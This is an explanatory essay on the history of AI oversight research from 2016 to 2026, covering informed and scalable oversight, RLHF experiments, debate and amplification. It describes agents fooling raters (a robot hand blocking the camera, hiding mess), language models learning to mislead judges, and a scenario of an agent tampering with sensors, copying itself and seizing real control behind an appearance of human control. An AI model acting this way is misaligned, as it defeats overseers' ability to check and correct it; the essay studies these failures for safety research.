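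The result matches one part of Christiano's argument. If disclosure lowers the reward, as it does when the reward for plagiarism falls from 0.9 to 0.2, training favours agents that don't disclose. But Google gave no bonus for information, so the run corresponds to the column with λ = 0 and doesn't show whether a bonus would lead an agent to misbehave in order to confess. Written reasoning also differs somewhat from a report to an overseer, because training may make certain words rarer in it without the model planning to conceal what it does. And Google's researchers could still find the shortcuts the model didn't mention by examining the solutions, whereas the overseer in the toy model has no second source of information.

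### Misleading work and expensive ratings

Three months after Christiano's post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which he co-wrote, gave a different supervision problem a name that has lasted longer, "scalable oversight". It was one of the paper's five practical research problems. The running example is a robot that cleans offices. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on each of many thousands of training examples. The robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible, and then it may sweep the mess under the rug.

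The remedy they discussed most fully is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which draws on one of Christiano's essays. The agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. It can learn, for example, that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good predictor of the result of a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is an easier substitute. Hiding the mess would break the link between visible dirt and the true reward, so a good learner should avoid it. In an active version, the agent chooses which episodes the user should inspect. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, and then trying Atari games, where the agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen questions.

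All of this assumes that the detailed inspection gets the right answer. Taylor and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight, which deals with feedback that is hard to get, from informed oversight, which deals with systems that are complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is easy to get. If the overseer had time to rate every output carefully, the cleaning robot's problem would disappear, but the engineer, who has already read plan Q with care, would still give it 0.9.

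The two problems are less distinct than this suggests. With unlimited time, a reader could compare a new novel with every old one, and even the shortcut in the toy model can be detected with 2⁸⁰ queries. One could say that informed oversight begins where a correct rating takes more work than any overseer could do, and where the agent can choose its output to increase that work. The second condition matters more. A dirty office does not become harder to inspect just because the robot would benefit, unless the robot acts to make inspection harder. Researchers later used "scalable oversight" for both problems.

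Taylor and colleagues hoped that work on AI transparency would help an overseer. Some existing methods could identify the input features that most affected a classification, and others could produce a list of rules short enough for a person to read in full. In one experiment, agents learned faster when trainers could see which actions the agents were considering. Similar additions to TAMER, the system trained by key presses, had mixed results. None of these methods was designed for a system that might try to mislead the person inspecting it.

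### Accepting only what the overseer understands

In a later online discussion, a reader asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but amplification could make up for that later. On this view, the engineer should reject plan Q because she can't follow the chemistry, and rejecting it does no harm.

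Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that this kind of knowledge is probably important to how people act intelligently. An overseer who insisted on understanding why an action works would have to forgo such actions until the agent became much more capable, and by then other useful actions would be just as hard to explain. Developers who gave up these actions would fall behind those who used them. MONA has much the same disadvantage when it rules out a surprising move in Go.

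The reader then suggested that the overseer could accept an action because it has visibly worked before. Christiano answered that this brings the original problem back, since the agent may know why an action that seemed to work was bad. He described an AI system that protects its user from attack and earns a high reward when the user sees no sign of one. It could earn the same reward by disabling whatever would have revealed the attack. He also doubted that one can sort actions into those the overseer understands and those it doesn't, because every action has many consequences that a person can foresee and many that they can't.

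The reader also proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano answered that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves generally know why it should work, so they are wrong only by bad luck. The exception is when they found the action by a very powerful search, and he thought such searches were dangerous for the same reason. An agent's knowledge comes from a great deal of training. The overseer can study the same training data, but it isn't guaranteed to learn everything the agent did.

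His reply is convincing as a case against a blanket rule, but it doesn't establish how often useful actions are inexplicable. If an engineer can follow most good plans for a waterworks, a town loses little by refusing the rest. Christiano later noted that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed to him the most serious problem, but he still maintained in the discussion that amplification would need a solution to it.

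## 2017–2018: first experiments, and tasks no human can judge

By 2017, Christiano was at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues, along with researchers at DeepMind, tried to make it practical to train modern agents with human ratings. They succeeded on tasks that people could judge quickly. In 2018, he co-wrote two papers about tasks that no human could judge.

### The backflip and the robot hand

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Instead, a person watched two one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices by giving each moment a reward and comparing the two clips' totals. The agent trained on this model's rewards while people kept comparing new clips.

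People rated less than 1% of what the agents did. Contractors were given a sentence or two of instructions and took three to five seconds per comparison, and at most five hours per task. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback beat a conventional learner trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

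The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a task that suits the method because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and that the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

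Two failures show different limits. In one test, a program that knew the true score compared the clips in place of people, but only at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and further comparisons during training could correct it. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object held its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people rating it. More ratings from the same angle would have rewarded the same behavior.

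The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. OpenAI concluded that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". The researchers allowed for human error in the reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person picks at random. This accounts for carelessness, but not for a misleading camera angle that fools everyone in the same direction. The white lines worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew what the raters were missing, whereas nobody has noticed the corrosion in plan Q or knows what to show the engineer.

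### A later test with language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in language models. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Wen and colleagues had reliable solutions to compare against, so they could measure the work's actual quality separately from how people judged it.

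They trained the story model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Rise in human approval after RLHF (points) | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
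|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved. People accepted 65% of the first trained model's wrong answers, up from 41% before training and worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The story models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed simple tests.

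The story experiments had a serious flaw, so these results support Christiano's worry less strongly than they seem to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't check the agent's answers. On most examples, training could therefore teach the agent little except how to sound convincing.

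Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two story experiments. They gave the whole story to both the agent and the reward model, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to truncated stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result is therefore sensitive to the setup. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. Jiaxin Wen, the original study's first author, replied that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, since people often have no time to check a long text.

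The original story experiments are decent evidence that RLHF teaches persuasion when neither the agent nor the judge has access to the truth, and weak evidence that ordinary training does. In the repaired version, being right seems to have been the easiest way to earn a high reward. Neither version tests the case that worried Christiano in 2016, in which the agent knows something the judge doesn't. The programming result is more reliable. The software cut short about a third of the problems there too, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

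*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplace products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but this doesn't show that people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

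### When people can judge only appearances

In March 2018, Christiano described the kind of powerful agent that he thought straightforward methods might produce. He meant it as a benchmark that any safer design would have to compete with. The agent searches through long sequences of actions and predicts what its cameras and instruments would record after each one. People score some of these sequences together with the predicted observations, and a reward model learns to predict their scores. The agent then carries out the sequence with the highest predicted score.

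As the search gets more powerful, people can no longer follow why each action is useful, and they have to judge a plan by whether its predicted consequences look good. But the observations show only a small part of the world. The agent can make them look good by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the instruments. Christiano expected the second to be much easier, because the real world imposes far more constraints than a set of readings. A search for high scores will therefore tend to find plans that control the readings instead of improving the world.

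Suppose the waterworks agent runs the plant itself, and officials score its plans by the predicted readings for cost, pressure and purity. Replacing corroded pipes takes money and months of work, while changing what a sensor reports may take a few lines of code. Officials would reject a plan that openly included tampering with a sensor. But the agent could cooperate with an outside hacker who corrupts the sensor, or put a copy of itself on another server to arrange the tampering. Christiano thought such schemes would be very hard to detect even if the agent were only as intelligent as a person.

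He considered two ways of choosing what to reward. People could reward the agent for keeping them in control, so that they could correct any mistakes later. But at best they can tell whether they seem to be in control, because they may have false information or the agent may not be carrying out their instructions faithfully. If real and apparent control differ at all, the agent can do better by taking real control and leaving people with the appearance of it. People could try to catch this by looking ahead to a time when they give an order and checking whether they get what they want, but that requires them to judge whether the outcome is good.

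The other approach is to reward good outcomes directly, which requires people to evaluate the whole world, perhaps far in the future and under conditions they have never encountered. Nobody can inspect a whole world the way the party planner's client can attend the party, so in practice people would evaluate what they saw on a screen.

The argument, which is not a proof, assumes a very powerful search and unaided raters, and it doesn't show how soon faking a result becomes easier than achieving it. Christiano hoped that amplification, together with better ways of checking an agent's behaviour, could produce an agent that was nearly as capable but lacked this flaw.

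### Tasks beyond human judgement

Two months later, in *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by how much people can do unaided. They borrowed the ranking from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. In the table, q is a question and H is the judge, who returns 1 to accept.

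| What the judge can do | Example | Formal version | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Say what a photograph shows | H(q) | P |
| Recognise a good answer x | Approve a backflip | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Judge x after hearing an objection y | Reject a plan after a critic points out the corrosion | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Judge after many replies | Score a finished game of Go | The same pattern with more turns | PSPACE |

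PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge could never count by hand. The agent also states the count for each half of the range, and an opponent picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this with that half, and after about 30 rounds the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

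Debate applies this to questions in ordinary language. Two agents give answers and take turns making short statements, a person decides which agent said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded this as an open empirical question, since people may believe what they want to hear.

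They tested a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the pictures. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and without this rule the figure fell to 74.4%. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them, which made lying harder than it would be in conversation.

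*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the hardest tasks, such as setting economic policy and designing a public transit system, as "beyond human scale". One person cannot perform these tasks or take in enough information to judge how well an agent performs them. Officials could wait and see how well a transit system works, but each new piece of feedback would take about ten years.

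In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the agent answer those, and the person combines the answers. The agent then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. In one of five toy tasks, the agent had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The question of where the item is after 40 shuffles can be split into where it is after 20, and where an item starting from that position is after 20 more.

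The agents learned all five tasks using between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a question, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program did the splitting in place of a person, using methods already known to work. The experiment therefore shows that the training process can be stable and efficient, but it doesn't show whether people can divide up real problems such as designing a transit system.

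### Whether the help can be trusted

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues were more optimistic about human judgement. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, but thought the assumption would hold again if the agent also had to explain its answer.

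They agreed that people cannot evaluate some outcomes unaided, such as the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. They proposed training one agent to help people evaluate the next. For example, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel could use simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. The helpers must cover everything that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. Plan Q, for example, would still pass if no helper checked for corrosion.

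Leike and colleagues supported their assumption with the common belief that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easier to check than to find. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the check in an NP problem always rejects a false solution, however cleverly designed, while a human evaluator may accept one. Turner's objection could therefore still hold.

They also left open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate. If each new agent had a 1% chance of introducing a lasting error, a chain of ten agents would have no such errors about 90% of the time, but a chain of a hundred only about 37% of the time. Later agents might instead find and correct earlier mistakes.

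Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, doubted in 2018 that amplification would preserve good intentions even if every helper had them. He compared the system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The whole system may understand something that the person inside does not, and then the person's good character has no influence on how the system uses that understanding. Yudkowsky asked how a large group of helpers, each working for a single day and starting with only basic arithmetic, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by blindly following steps, none of them could tell whether the result was being used for good or ill.

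Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system made of well-intentioned parts must be well intentioned. In his view, bad behaviour arises from particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that were free of such pressures, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-intentioned helpers could still carry out a dangerous search together, which would bring back the original problem. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break down difficult thinking into understandable parts, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

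Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. Christiano's answer relied on a smarter overseer with insight into how the agent thinks (the problem of informed oversight) and on a separate search for situations in which the agent would behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The toy tasks cannot settle this disagreement, because the program that split up the questions already encoded how the parts fitted together.

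### Assisted judgement in 2026

In 2018, computer programs could not converse well enough for a serious debate in ordinary language. They now can, and researchers have held debates about stories that the judges could not read in full. As in the digit experiment, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues had proposed this gap in information as a substitute for agents that think better than the judge, which did not yet exist for most tasks. A gap in information is easier to overcome than a gap in reasoning ability, because a debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting the relevant sentence. In a dispute about a long chain of reasoning, there may be nothing so simple to quote.

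In the repaired story experiment of Chandna and colleagues, training worked much better once both the agent and its judge had the text, which also suggests that information helps. Wen and colleagues had less success looking inside the agent, using a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the detector had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that arose from RLHF. However, an agent that never had the information it needed to answer may have had no hidden knowledge of the truth for a detector to find.

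Mathematics has changed more. Irving and colleagues imagined a person judging a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the person had never studied. The debaters would narrow their dispute to one step simple enough for the person to check. Proof-checking programs such as Lean make the debate unnecessary by verifying every step once someone has written the proof in a formal language. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI system in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

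People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a passage from the post about 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result, so Lean has not confirmed the proof of the conjecture. Xena also recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, since an AI system might exploit a bug in the checker.

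A mathematician can now judge some results whose proofs nobody has time to read, because comparing a formal statement with a paper's claim is usually far less work than checking the proof. This helps the waterworks engineer much less, because a checker could verify the calculations in plan Q but not that they included every chemical reaction that matters in the town's pipes.
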